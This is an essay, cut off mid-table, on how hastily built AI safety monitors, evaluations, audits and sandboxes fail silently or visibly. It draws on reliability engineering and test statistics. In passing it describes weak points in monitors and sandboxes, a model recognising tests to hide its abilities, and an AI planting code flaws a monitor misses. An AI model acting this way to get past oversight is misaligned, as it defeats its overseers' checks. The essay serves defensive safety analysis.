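# Silent and visible failure of AI safety measures put in place in haste

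## Rushed developers and the two ways a safety measure can fail

AI developers use safety measures to find or reduce the danger from their systems. A safety measure may be a program that monitors an AI at work, a test of what the AI can do, an outside audit, or a sealed-off computer where the AI can act without doing harm. All of these take time to do well, and developers racing to release new models are often short of time. A rushed measure may not work. The failure is visible if the people who depend on the measure can see that it isn't working, and silent if the results look the same as those from a working measure.

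Suppose a developer has one week before it starts using a new model inside the company, and its safety staff spend the week building a monitor and an evaluation. A monitor is a system, usually another AI model, that reads what an AI does and flags suspect behaviour for people to review. The staff have no time to adjust its sensitivity, so it flags 4,000 actions a day, and the reviewers can read perhaps 200. An evaluation is a test of what an AI can do or tends to do, and this one consists of forty blunt requests for help with an attack on a power grid. Almost any current model would refuse these requests, and the new model refuses all forty. It would have helped with the same attack if someone had asked in small steps over a long conversation, but nobody had time to write that test.

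Both measures are defective. By the second day the reviewers know the monitor isn't working because they can't clear its queue, and they can lower its sensitivity, ask for more staff or warn their managers that the AI is effectively running unmonitored. The evaluation has produced a score of forty out of forty, the same score a harmless model would get, so nobody has a reason to check it again.

### Where the question comes from

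*Ten people on the inside*, a January 2025 post by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes four sets of conditions under which a developer might have to deal with dangerous AI. The first is a "safety case" regime, named after the written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers in this regime are so careful that the overall risk would be minimal if all developers behaved this way. Shlegeris roughly estimates that such a developer's AIs would have a less than 1% chance of escaping in the first year of deployment, or less than 5% if the model is trying pretty hard to get round the safety measures. He doubts that competition will leave developers room to be this careful.

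The "rushed reasonable developer" would like to be careful but is too rushed to be. The "rushed unreasonable developer" is incompetent at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. In the "existential war" regime, the developer is fighting an enemy and considers losing to that enemy as bad as losing to AI, so it should take far bigger risks.

Shlegeris then describes one version of the unreasonable case, a company in which only ten people take the risk of misaligned AI seriously. They can do what they like as long as tolerating them is easier than firing them. Their measures therefore have to use few resources (he sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's computing power) and be very easy for everyone else to follow. He sets these requirements for the unreasonable company, but a reasonable developer in a rush has obvious reasons to like such measures too.

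Some readers of *Ten people on the inside* thought even this was too hopeful. One commenter, citing experience at Google, objected that almost no useful measure leaves everyone's work undisturbed, and put the likely share of computing power closer to 0.3%. The commenter made an exception for monitoring that reviews the company's internal AI use after the fact, because it would disrupt little. If that is right, the measure most likely to stay in place at such a company is one that few people outside a small team ever look at.

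Shlegeris sorts measures by cost and burden, not by whether anyone would notice if one stopped working. The monitor and the evaluation in the example could cost the same and bother equally few colleagues, so his test would rank them equally. How rushed developers are also varies. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) later sorted the conditions by political will and the time it allows: ten years under strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures a lead, two to nine months if a leading company uses its own lead for safety, and, in the least favorable case, a small internal team with little computing power and minimal support.

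In April 2025, The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relayed a Financial Times report that GPT-4 had been tested for six months, while testers of OpenAI's later o3 model had only days. The report relied on accounts from people involved in the testing. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, responded that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

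Anthropic reported in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety report that accompanies a release) that its staff, under time pressure, had used the model to debug the software that evaluated it and to analyse the results. It warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. Anthropic judged the risk small for this model, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. That reason is weaker if the search for such goals relied on software the model had helped debug.

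People disagree about whether a given company counts as reasonable. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (thezvi) quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in the autumn of 2026, as saying that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a blunter complaint from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that many times, companies have not deployed internal safeguards at all. A missing safeguard is a different problem from a broken one, because staff who know that they have no monitor will not count on one.

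### Four kinds of measure, and what haste leaves out

The careful version of a monitor is fairly well known. In *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, miclchen describes OpenAI's monitor, which covers about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic and reads the full history of each session within 30 minutes of its end. A team with only a week to build one will probably cover just the main coding tool, show the monitor only the last few actions, and guess at the level of suspicion that triggers an alert. If that level is too low, alerts arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, and if it is too high, reviewers get few alerts even when there is misbehavior to catch.

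In evaluations, researchers usually give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Thorough evaluations take a lot of work. According to The Decoder, testing for help with biological weapons requires custom datasets, outside experts and fine-tuning (further training on specialised material, which gives some idea of how dangerous the model could become if someone were determined to misuse it), and OpenAI had done this only on older, less capable models. A former technical employee also criticised testing intermediate versions of a model as bad practice, though OpenAI said these were nearly identical to the final ones. A short schedule also leaves little room for testing long conversations. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an Anthropic paper of November 2026, which argued that single-prompt tests and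 refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. A model may answer properly at first and then give way as a user gradually changes the context.

Haste worsens a weakness in safety testing that more time alone would not fully fix. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told the American broadcaster NPR, for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of the test.

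An audit is an examination of a system, or of a developer's safety claims, by people who did not make them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, including the claim that the model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR drew on the company's documents, outside research and its own measurements of the model. A plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog goes further for audits of the model itself. Staff would repeat them at several points in training, use many methods in parallel, and rewind the training if they found signs of misalignment. A hurried audit happens once, near the end, and uses one method or only the developer's own paperwork, but it also produces a signed report.

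Isolated test environments are computers with no route to the internet or to the company's real systems, so that an AI can act in them without consequences. When Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 through Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, it gave each task its own isolated container. Setting up a container is quick, but a team in a hurry will skip testing whether anything can get out of it, which means trying every network route, searching for forgotten passwords, and watching the traffic at the boundary. A leaky environment runs the tasks and returns the scores just as a sealed one would.

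### Visible and silent failure

A safety measure fails visibly when it stops working and the people relying on it can tell from what they ordinarily see. It fails silently when it stops working, or never worked, but its output looks the same as it would if the measure worked. A fault that only a special investigation would reveal is a silent failure until someone investigates.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) formalizes this idea. Let *M* be a measurement of an AI system, and let *D* be the spread of readings that *M* gives when nothing is wrong. A failing state *s* is "evaluation-blind" if the reading *M*(*s*) is indistinguishable from *D*, within some tolerance, and no other signal reveals the failure. Across all measurements in use, δ equals 1 if at least one reading falls outside its normal range and 0 if none does. In the forty-question example, *M* is the score, *D* is at or near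 forty, the dangerous model scores forty, and δ is 0.

Bajaj also separates structural blindness, where no measurement computed from the available signals would expose the failure, from incidental blindness, where a suitable measurement exists but nobody has set it up. The forty questions are a case of incidental blindness, since a longer conversation would have exposed the model. Most silent failures caused by haste are probably incidental too, because a rushed team mainly drops work it already knows how to do.

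Bajaj's definition begins with an AI system that is failing, but a safety measure's failure has to be distinguished from misbehaviour by the AI. A monitor can work perfectly while the AI behaves badly, provided the monitor flags the behaviour and a reviewer reads the alert. A monitor can also fail while the AI behaves well. If it lost its data feed a month ago and the AI has done nothing wrong since, its report of no incidents is true only by luck, because the report would be the same if the AI had misbehaved all month. A long run of days without incident reports is therefore poor evidence that a monitor works.

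Engineers of particle accelerators face the same difficulty. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, notes that when a protection system has an undetected internal fault, the loss of protection may become apparent only the next time the system has to act. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) claims that silent omissions do more damage than false alarms in safety-critical settings. This is an assertion rather than a measurement, but it is worth taking seriously because a silent omission, unlike a false alarm, doesn't alert anyone.

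Whether a failure is visible depends on who is looking. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (2017) sorts ordinary software failures by who can detect them. When a program crashes without warning, the user detects the failure but the program does not. When a flight simulator models the flight conditions slightly wrongly, neither the software nor an ordinary user can detect it, although someone who knows the simulator well might. Observers at AI companies differ in the same way. A reviewer with 3,800 unread alerts sees the failure every morning, while an executive whose weekly summary reads "monitoring in place" sees nothing wrong. When an evaluation is thin, the engineer who wrote it may be the only one who knows, and everyone else sees a pass. For safety, it matters most whether someone with the authority to act learns of the failure.

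The measure itself will seldom help. In every silent failure that *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) observed in systems of AI agents, the failing component went on reporting that it was operational, and the discovery came from wrong output further down the line or from an outside audit. (The pattern is partly true by selection, as a component that reported its own fault would hardly count as a silent failure.)

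Visibility is also a matter of degree, and it can be measured by detection delay, the time from when a measure starts failing to when someone responsible understands that it has failed. Bajaj uses three grades: immediate, when an alert fires within minutes; delayed, when discovery takes hours to days; and silent, when discovery takes weeks to months and comes through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* treats the time needed to recognise an internal failure as a separate quantity, which engineers must add to the time the protective response takes. The delay might be a day for the monitor with the overflowing queue, while for the forty questions it starts on the day the developer first trusts the score and may never end.

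A visible failure can also become silent. Reviewers flooded with alerts may start closing them unread, or somebody may raise the threshold until the queue looks manageable. The backlog goes away, but the monitor still misses what it should catch. A silent failure can become visible on its own when small errors, each too slight to trigger a check, add up until somebody notices the total. Staff can also expose it with a known-positive test, which means feeding the measure an example it should catch and seeing whether it does.

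### Haste tolerance, reliance and false assurance

Safety measures differ in haste tolerance, which is how much of a measure's value remains when a developer puts it in place quickly and carelessly. If a carefully built monitor would catch 80 of every 100 harmful actions and a rushed one catches 40, half the value remains. An isolated environment with one open network route could lose much more of its value, because an AI that finds the route is no longer isolated.

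That calculation covers only the protection that haste removes, but developers also act on the results of their safety measures. Reliance is the extra risk a developer accepts because it believes a measure works. For example, it might let a model change the company's own code after a good evaluation result when it would not have done so otherwise. Relying on a sound measure is sensible, and is much of the reason for having one. False assurance is confidence in safety based on a measure that is not working. A developer with false assurance lacks the protection it thought it had, and if it also gives the model more access, it takes on a new risk that the measure does nothing to reduce.

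Suppose a rushed developer can put only one of two safety measures in place. The first would keep half its value when done in haste, but its failures would go unnoticed. The second would keep only a third, and staff would know within a day if it broke. Haste tolerance alone favours the first. How much protection the developer should give up for a measure whose failure it would notice depends on how often hurried measures fail unnoticed, how long those failures last, and how much extra risk developers take on in the meantime. It also depends on how people respond to the failures they see, since a company may deal with an annoying measure by removing it.

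## Theory: what an unnoticed fault costs

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants and automatic stops for trains have long had to quantify faults that nobody notices. A safety valve on a storage tank may go years before it has to close. If it seizes up in the second year, the tank looks the same until it overfills. This branch of engineering is called functional safety. Its general standard, IEC 61508, applies to electronic safety systems in any industry.

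### Detected and undetected failures

In *Reliability of Safety Systems*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Rausand explains how engineers classify failures under the standard. A failure is dangerous if it could leave the safety system unable to act, and safe otherwise. For example, a valve that closes for no reason and halts production is a safe failure. A dangerous failure counts as detected if diagnostic tests or normal operation reveal it. Otherwise it is undetected and stays hidden until someone tests the whole system or the system fails to act when needed.

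Dangerous detected failures occur at a rate L_DD, and dangerous undetected ones at a rate L_DU. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the diagnostics catch, or L_DD / (L_DD + L_DU). It doesn't count faults found only in a proof test, which is a full test that engineers run to find hidden faults so they can restore the system to its designed state.

For an AI monitor, L_DD is roughly the rate of visible failures and L_DU the rate of silent ones. A monitor that crashes and pages the on-call engineer adds to L_DD, while one that loses its data feed and keeps reporting no incidents adds to L_DU. The known-positive test is the closest equivalent to a proof test.

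With these rates, engineers can estimate how much of the time a single safeguard is out of action:

share of time out of action ≈ L_DU × T/2 + L_DD × R

A detected fault lasts only as long as its repair, which takes an average time R. A hidden fault can begin at any point in the interval T between full tests, so on average it begins halfway through and lasts for T/2.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the hidden part more carefully. If faults arrive at a constant rate L_DU, the probability that the safeguard has already failed by time *t* is 1 − e^(−L_DU × *t*). When L_DU × *t* is small, this is close to L_DU × *t*, which averages L_DU × T/2 over the interval from 0 to T. They call this average "unknown unavailability", because nobody is aware that the safeguard has failed, and the time under repair "known unavailability".

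Versions of the formula differ in how they treat repair time. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), training material from an industry group, includes it for hidden faults too, since they still need repair after a test finds them. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, guidance from the British safety regulator, leaves it out, assuming that repairs take little time compared with the interval between tests.

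Suppose a safeguard develops one dangerous fault per 1,000 days on average, engineers test it fully every 360 days, and a repair takes 2 days. With 90% diagnostic coverage, hidden faults occur at a rate of 0.0001 per day (L_DU) and detected faults at 0.0009 per day (L_DD). A hidden fault lasts 180 days on average, half the test interval, so hidden faults keep the safeguard down 0.0001 × 180, or 1.8%, of the time. Detected faults add 0.0009 × 2, or about 0.2%, for a total of about 2%. With 10% coverage, the two rates swap. Hidden faults then keep the safeguard down 0.0009 × 180, or 16.2%, of the time, and detected faults add almost nothing.

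The safeguard breaks equally often in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how long each fault lasts. A fault lasts 180 days on average if nobody notices it and 2 days if somebody does. If staff noticed every fault, a safeguard that broke about every 11 days would work for about as much of the year as one that broke every 1,000 days without anyone noticing.

Detected faults may reduce protection even less than this. Lundteigen and Rausand count repair time as lost protection only if the plant keeps running during the repair. An AI developer could also pause the model while it fixes the monitor, and would lose time but no safety. A rushed developer may well decide to keep the model running, but it can't make that decision at all if the failure is silent.

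The formula is a first-order approximation, and *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, an engineering textbook, restricts such approximations to very small failure rates. The error hardly matters at 90% coverage, but at 10% coverage the formula gives a hidden downtime of 16.2%, while the exact figure is 14.6%. The formula's result is too high because it includes new faults in a safeguard that has already failed.

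Full tests are also easy for a manager with a deadline to cut, because they nearly always pass. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with two hidden failures per million hours, tested once a year, would pass its tests for about 56 years on average before failing one. But in the example with 10% coverage, testing every 720 days instead of every 360 would nearly double the hidden downtime.

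### Why the formula fits hurried AI measures badly

The downtime formula assumes a safeguard that works on the first day and breaks later. A measure built in a week is more likely to be broken from the start. Rausand's slides cover such faults, but the formula has no term for them. They arise before or during installation and include mistakes in a software specification and the choice of the wrong component.

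Suppose a monitor built in a hurry has a hypothetical 30% chance of not working at launch. Until somebody tests it, it is expected to provide no protection 30% of the time, even if new faults are rare. If the first full test comes on day 360, the expected time without protection is 108 days. If the test comes on day one and a repair takes two days, the expected time is less than a day. Textbook safeguards wear out, so engineers spread their tests over the years, but a rushed AI team gets most of the benefit from a single test before anyone relies on the measure.

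Estimating the failure rates is a deeper problem. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, quotes the standard's distinction between random hardware failures, which result from physical degradation, and systematic failures, which follow deterministically from a cause such as a design error. Engineers can predict the rate of random failures with reasonable accuracy because they have watched many similar parts wear out, but according to the standard they cannot do this for systematic failures. The standard also notes that maintenance that doesn't change the design will usually leave the cause in place, so restarting a badly designed monitor usually won't fix it.

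Nearly everything that goes wrong with a hurried AI measure is systematic in this sense, so anyone who gives a value of L_DU for an AI monitor is guessing. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects more broadly to borrowing hardware methods for AI. She argues that measuring safety with techniques that assume random failures is a poor way to uncover the design problems that cause actual failures.

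*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) offers a partial answer to this objection. It analyses a deterministic image-recognition network, so the same image always produces the same mistake. Treating the images as random draws gives the network a failure probability that can be used in an ordinary reliability calculation. This assumption is reasonable for a camera that sees whatever is on its route, but less so for a monitor watching an AI that can look for the monitor's weak spots, because the AI could then choose the inputs.

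The formula also assumes that each full test finds every fault, which Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call "overly optimistic for many applications". Creating a real emergency to test a safeguard is often impractical or dangerous. The 61508 Association gives the example of a shutdown valve. Engineers can close it, time it and inspect it, but without a leak test they will miss internal leakage, which accounts for 15% of its failures in the data the Association uses. A test without one therefore finds 85% of hidden faults, and the rest remain until someone returns the valve to as-new condition.

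Small gaps in testing add up. The Association recalculated the risk reduction factor of a sample system, assuming that tests would find between 85% and 98% of the hidden faults in each part instead of all of them. The factor fell from 717 to 295.

A hurried AI safety measure and its test may well share the same defect. An engineer who never thought of an attack spread over a long conversation will leave it out of both the monitor and the monitor's test. The monitor will pass that test every time, so running it more often won't reveal the fault. Bajaj describes the limiting case, in which the average time to detection is infinite as long as the set of measurements stays the same. Only something outside that set, such as an audit, can expose the failure.

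Extra copies of the same monitor would not solve this either. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a system with three identical components that fails when two of them fail. If 10% of hidden failures affect all three at once, those shared failures account for about 87% of the system's hidden downtime. Three copies of one badly designed monitor would share nearly all their failures.

The car industry relies on independent checks to catch unnoticed faults. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires separate safety mechanisms that detect faults with sufficient diagnostic coverage. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) applies this to AI with a monitor generated from formal specifications of safe behaviour. The monitor can switch the vehicle to a safe state even if the AI gives no sign of trouble. However, it covers only what its specifications cover, and good specifications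 are slow to write, so a team with only a week will probably skip them.

An AI safety measure can fail when it is needed and the fault may still go unnoticed, which is less likely with a valve. A hidden valve fault in a plant lasts only until the next test or emergency, because people notice when a tank overflows. If an AI plants a subtle flaw in the company's code and the monitor misses it, there may be no visible sign of the failure, and staff will still believe that the monitor works.

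So the 2% and 16% figures can't be used to estimate how often an AI company's monitor is down. The comparison they illustrate is more robust, because the protection a measure loses depends on how long its faults last as well as how often they occur. The difference between a two-day fault and a half-year fault is so large that the comparison holds even if the rates are considerably wrong.

### A monitor with too many alerts

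An alert flood seems better than a silent failure, since reviewers can hardly miss it. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 actions a day and reviewers can read 200. The backlog grows by 800 flags a day. After 30 days it reaches 24,000, which would take the reviewers 120 days to clear even if no more arrived.

The backlog's effect on safety depends on the order in which reviewers read the flags. If they take the oldest first, they will eventually reach every one, but an action flagged at the end of day 10 is number 10,000 in the queue, and they won't get to it until day 50. Each day the monitor runs adds four days to the wait. If they pick flags at random from each day's batch, they read a fifth of them promptly and will probably never see the rest.

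Suppose also that the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions. Reviewers who pick at random see only 18 of every 100 harmful actions, because they read a fifth of the 90 flagged. Another 72 sit in the backlog, and the monitor misses the remaining 10.

After a few weeks of this, the team raises the alert threshold until only 200 flags arrive each day, and the backlog stops growing. But the monitor now flags only 50% of harmful actions, because many of them looked no more suspicious than the harmless ones that used to fill the queue.

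| Out of every 100 harmful actions | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer reads the alert | 18 | 50 |
| The alert sits unread in the backlog | 72 | 0 |
| The monitor never flags the action | 10 | 50 |

Raising the threshold made the monitor protect the company better than it did during the flood, because reviewers now see 50 of every 100 harmful actions instead of 18. But the harmful actions they miss are now harder to notice. Before the change, most of those actions left a record in a backlog that everyone knew about. Now 50 of every 100 escape without any record, and the queue is empty by the end of each day, as it would be if the monitor caught everything.

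The effect on safety therefore depends on what the managers believe. While the backlog was growing, they had good reason to treat the AI as mostly unmonitored. Once the queue is under control, they may decide that the monitor works and give the AI access to more sensitive systems, even though half of its harmful actions would go unseen. The new threshold is an improvement if they know about this 50% miss rate and plan for it, but a rushed team is unlikely to have measured it.

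*From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) lists alert fatigue, in which people ignore warnings after too many false alarms, and silent failure, in which monitoring stops without notice, as separate faults. It mentions rail operators who missed real warnings among false ones and clinicians who missed critical cases for the same reason. In the threshold example, an attempt to fix alert fatigue causes a silent failure. In the downtime formula, a repair is supposed to return the safeguard to full working order, but this repair replaces a detected fault with an undetected one.

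The team could still catch some of what the new threshold misses by reviewing a small random sample of the flags it drops. If the AI takes 10 harmful actions a day, the old threshold would have flagged 9 of them and the new one flags 5, so about 4 a day are among the 800 flags the team no longer receives. A reviewer who read 20 of those 800 at random each day would find a harmful action about every ten days. This would take a tenth of the team's reading time, and the team would detect the problem in a week or two when it might otherwise have gone unnoticed indefinitely. The method works only if harmful actions are fairly common, because at one a month the same sampling would take years to find anything.

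### What a perfect score shows

A shallow evaluation produces a score once, and it has no queue whose overflow would show that it is failing. Even a perfect score leaves open how dangerous the model could be.

If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it goes through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When no failures are observed, setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For *n* above 30, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

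Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to fellow surgeons when some were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon who has operated on 100 patients without a disaster can rule out a disaster rate much above 3%, but not a rate of 1% or 2%.

Suppose a model that passes 100 trials has a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The 3% bound is correct, but it is thirty times the true rate, and a model with that rate would pass all 100 trials about 90% of the time (0.999^100 is 0.905). If the developer then used it for 100,000 similar requests a day, it would fail about 100 times a day. The forty blunt requests in the opening example are even weaker evidence, since refusing all forty is compatible with a failure rate of 7%, even on equally blunt requests.

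Some researchers who find no errors do report an upper limit on the error rate. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests a method of evaluating AI, found no false detections among 20 components and reported an upper limit of 13.9% on the false detection rate. It adds that this result does not mean the evaluator never produces false positives. Reporting the limit takes no extra testing, so even a rushed team can do it.

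*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% upper bounds to be conservative may backfire in later decisions. A team that treated the bound as an estimate would rate a model with 100 clean trials as ten times as dangerous as one with 1,000, when the only known difference is the amount of testing. The paper recommends using everything already known about the risk and keeping the full range of uncertainty.

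### Tests that dangerous models also pass

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a pass should change a developer's mind. The chance that a model is dangerous, given that it passed, is

P(dangerous | pass) = P(pass | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(pass)

where P(pass) counts the passes of safe and dangerous models together. Suppose the developer starts with a 20% suspicion that its new model is dangerous. If safe and dangerous models alike always refuse the forty blunt requests, then P(pass | dangerous) and P(pass) are both 1 and cancel out. The suspicion was 20% before the test and is 20% after it. The same would be true if both kinds of model passed half the time, because only the difference between them matters.

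| Test the model passes | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance that a safe model passes | Suspicion after a pass (20% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty blunt requests | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 100 trials, dangerous model fails 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 100% | 18% |
| 3,000 trials, dangerous model fails 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 100% | 1.2% |
| A skilled attempt to provoke harm | 10% | 90% | 2.7% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses illustrative rates, not measured ones, to show how much evidence a skilled red team provides when it fails. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. If a red team can provoke harm from 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed list of prompts, used to distinguish a harm rate of 1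 in 1,000 from half that rate, would need about 4,400 harmless answers to provide equally strong evidence. If the red team succeeds against 90% of safe and dangerous models alike, its failure provides no evidence about whether a model is dangerous.

This partly helps a rushed developer, because a few days of skilled attack may be more useful than thousands of extra questions, provided that the attackers can tell dangerous models from safe ones. To check that they can, the developer has to run the known-positive test again, this time by having them try their method on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur claims that developers routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests detect them. Without that figure, an outsider can't tell whether a clean result came from a test like the one in the last row of the table or the one in the first.

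Kaur also defends simple benchmarks against critics who consider them close to worthless. If a harm occurs in 1% of responses, 299 independent prompts are enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, has more than enough. A clean result on it would cut the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of nearly 14. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 responses, a clean result on the same prompts would shift the corresponding odds by less than 3%. So haste does much less damage to tests for common failures than to tests for rare and catastrophic ones.

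The number of trials needed also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and treats releasing an unsafe model as a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator would need 915 clean prompts to tell a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and 92,097 to tell a rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 20,000. The mathematics is simple and sound, but the harm rates are assumptions, because developers have published few measurements for current models.

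These calculations apply only to prompts like the ones in the test. Testing a model with blunt requests, however many, can't establish any limit on how often it helps someone who asks in small steps. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, and real attacks might look much more like the benchmarks, but there is no large public collection of attacks to check.

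### When trials depend on one another

The 3/*n* rule holds only for independent trials, and a hurried evaluation rarely has many. The quickest way to get 100 questions is to write ten and have a model rephrase each one ten times. If the tested model refuses one version of a question, it will probably refuse the others too, so those later refusals add less evidence than the first.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) takes from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. For groups of *m* related trials, the design effect is roughly 1 + ρ(*m* − 1), where ρ is the correlation within a group, from 0 for unrelated trials to 1 for trials that always agree. The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect.

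For ten groups of ten questions with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 100 questions then give only as much information as about 53 independent ones, so for a score of 100 out of 100, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3% to nearly 6%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out that if the versions of each question always agree, each group counts as a single observation. The developer then has ten trials, and the same score gives an upper bound of 26%.

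Dependence raises the bound after a perfect score more than it widens the margin of error around an average score. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 4 doubles it. The bound grows roughly in proportion to the design effect itself, so it would roughly quadruple. Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into the formula is only a rule of thumb and recommends modelling the correlation instead, but both methods raise the bound.

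Running the same test again adds even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge the same items ten times each and measured how much the judgements agreed. On one benchmark, ten judgements from the least correlated model were equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. For the most correlated model, ten were equivalent to 1.116 and twenty to 1.123. A team that has one model grade each answer ten times therefore learns little more than it would from grading each answer once.

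Published results often leave out what a reader would need to correct for this. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the share of prompts that failed, but not the share of responses, which are what users receive. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both failures and trials, and none that indicated how far the trials depended on one another.

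Dependence between answers is worst when a model can recognise that it is being tested. If a single decision to behave well under testing determines all its answers, more questions mostly confirm that decision. Kaur argues that such a test can provide only a limited amount of information, however many questions it contains. Recognising the test would also weaken the check against a model known to be dangerous. If that model does not hide its abilities and the new one does, the check will make the evaluation look more sensitive than it is.

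## Experiments and re-examinations: what shallow evaluations and audits miss

The calculations above used assumed failure rates. Researchers have also compared quick checks with deeper ones on real models, planted faults in models to see whether auditors would find them, and re-examined tests and safety arguments that others had accepted. Very few of these studies varied how much time the evaluators had, so most of the results below measure only what a shallow check misses. They don't show how often a deadline makes a check shallow.

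### Three responses against a hundred

Safety benchmarks usually put each risky request to a model once. If the model refuses nineteen times out of twenty, a single try will probably record a refusal. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested the effect of repeating the same request many times.

Broadwater tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a public benchmark that sorts risky requests by type. All four models are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. For the shallow test, Broadwater collected three responses per prompt at temperature 0, the setting at which a model's choice of words is least random, for a total of about 675 responses per model. For the deeper test, Broadwater collected 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20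 at 0.8, for a total of about 38,000 per model.

In the shallow test, 82% of prompt-model pairs produced no failures. Three of the models failed in roughly 7% to 11% of their responses and the fourth in about 32%, counting incoherent answers as well as harmful ones. In the deeper test, many prompts that had looked safe produced occasional failures, even at temperature 0. For some of these prompts, the model switched between refusing and complying with the same request. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate settled only after 20 to 50 responses. Failure rates differed by up to a factor of two between models with similar benchmark scores. Broadwater also reports that some models that had looked good dropped in the ranking, while some with modest scores proved steadier.

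Simple arithmetic explains the result for single prompts. A prompt that fails one time in twenty has an 86% chance of giving three clean responses in a row and less than a 1% chance of giving a hundred in a row. By the reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule, three clean responses can't rule out a 60% failure rate on that prompt. An attacker can also repeat a request, and has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty tries at the same prompt.

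Broadwater's broader claim, that shallow testing systematically underestimates risk, is weaker. Three responses to each of 225 prompts give a rougher estimate of a model's average failure rate than a hundred responses to each would, but the estimate shouldn't be systematically lower if the responses are independent. Yet in a preliminary run on Gemma, the estimated rate climbed steadily from near zero as the number of samples grew. Ordinary sampling wouldn't produce that pattern, so it may come from the way Broadwater calculated the rate.

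The change in ranking is also hard to interpret because the text doesn't list each model's failure rate in the deeper test, and the two rankings use different scores. The benchmark gives half marks for a refusal, while the deeper measure counts only failed responses, so two models could swap places without any extra sampling. The shallow test's three samples were still enough to identify the worst model, which failed about three times as often as the next worst, but they missed occasional failures on particular prompts.

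### Stopping the model early

Evaluators can also save time by cutting each attempt short. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much ability this hides. Their study for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is the best available evidence on how evaluators' effort affects test results.

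The researchers ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and recorded how the scores rose with the number of tokens a model could use. A token is a short piece of text, usually a word or part of one, and the count includes what the model reads as well as what it writes. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, each model made ten separate attempts at every task and could submit many answers in each. In half the attempts, it was told whether each answer was right. The table compares scores at the token budgets evaluators usually allow with scores at the study's larger budgets.

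| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
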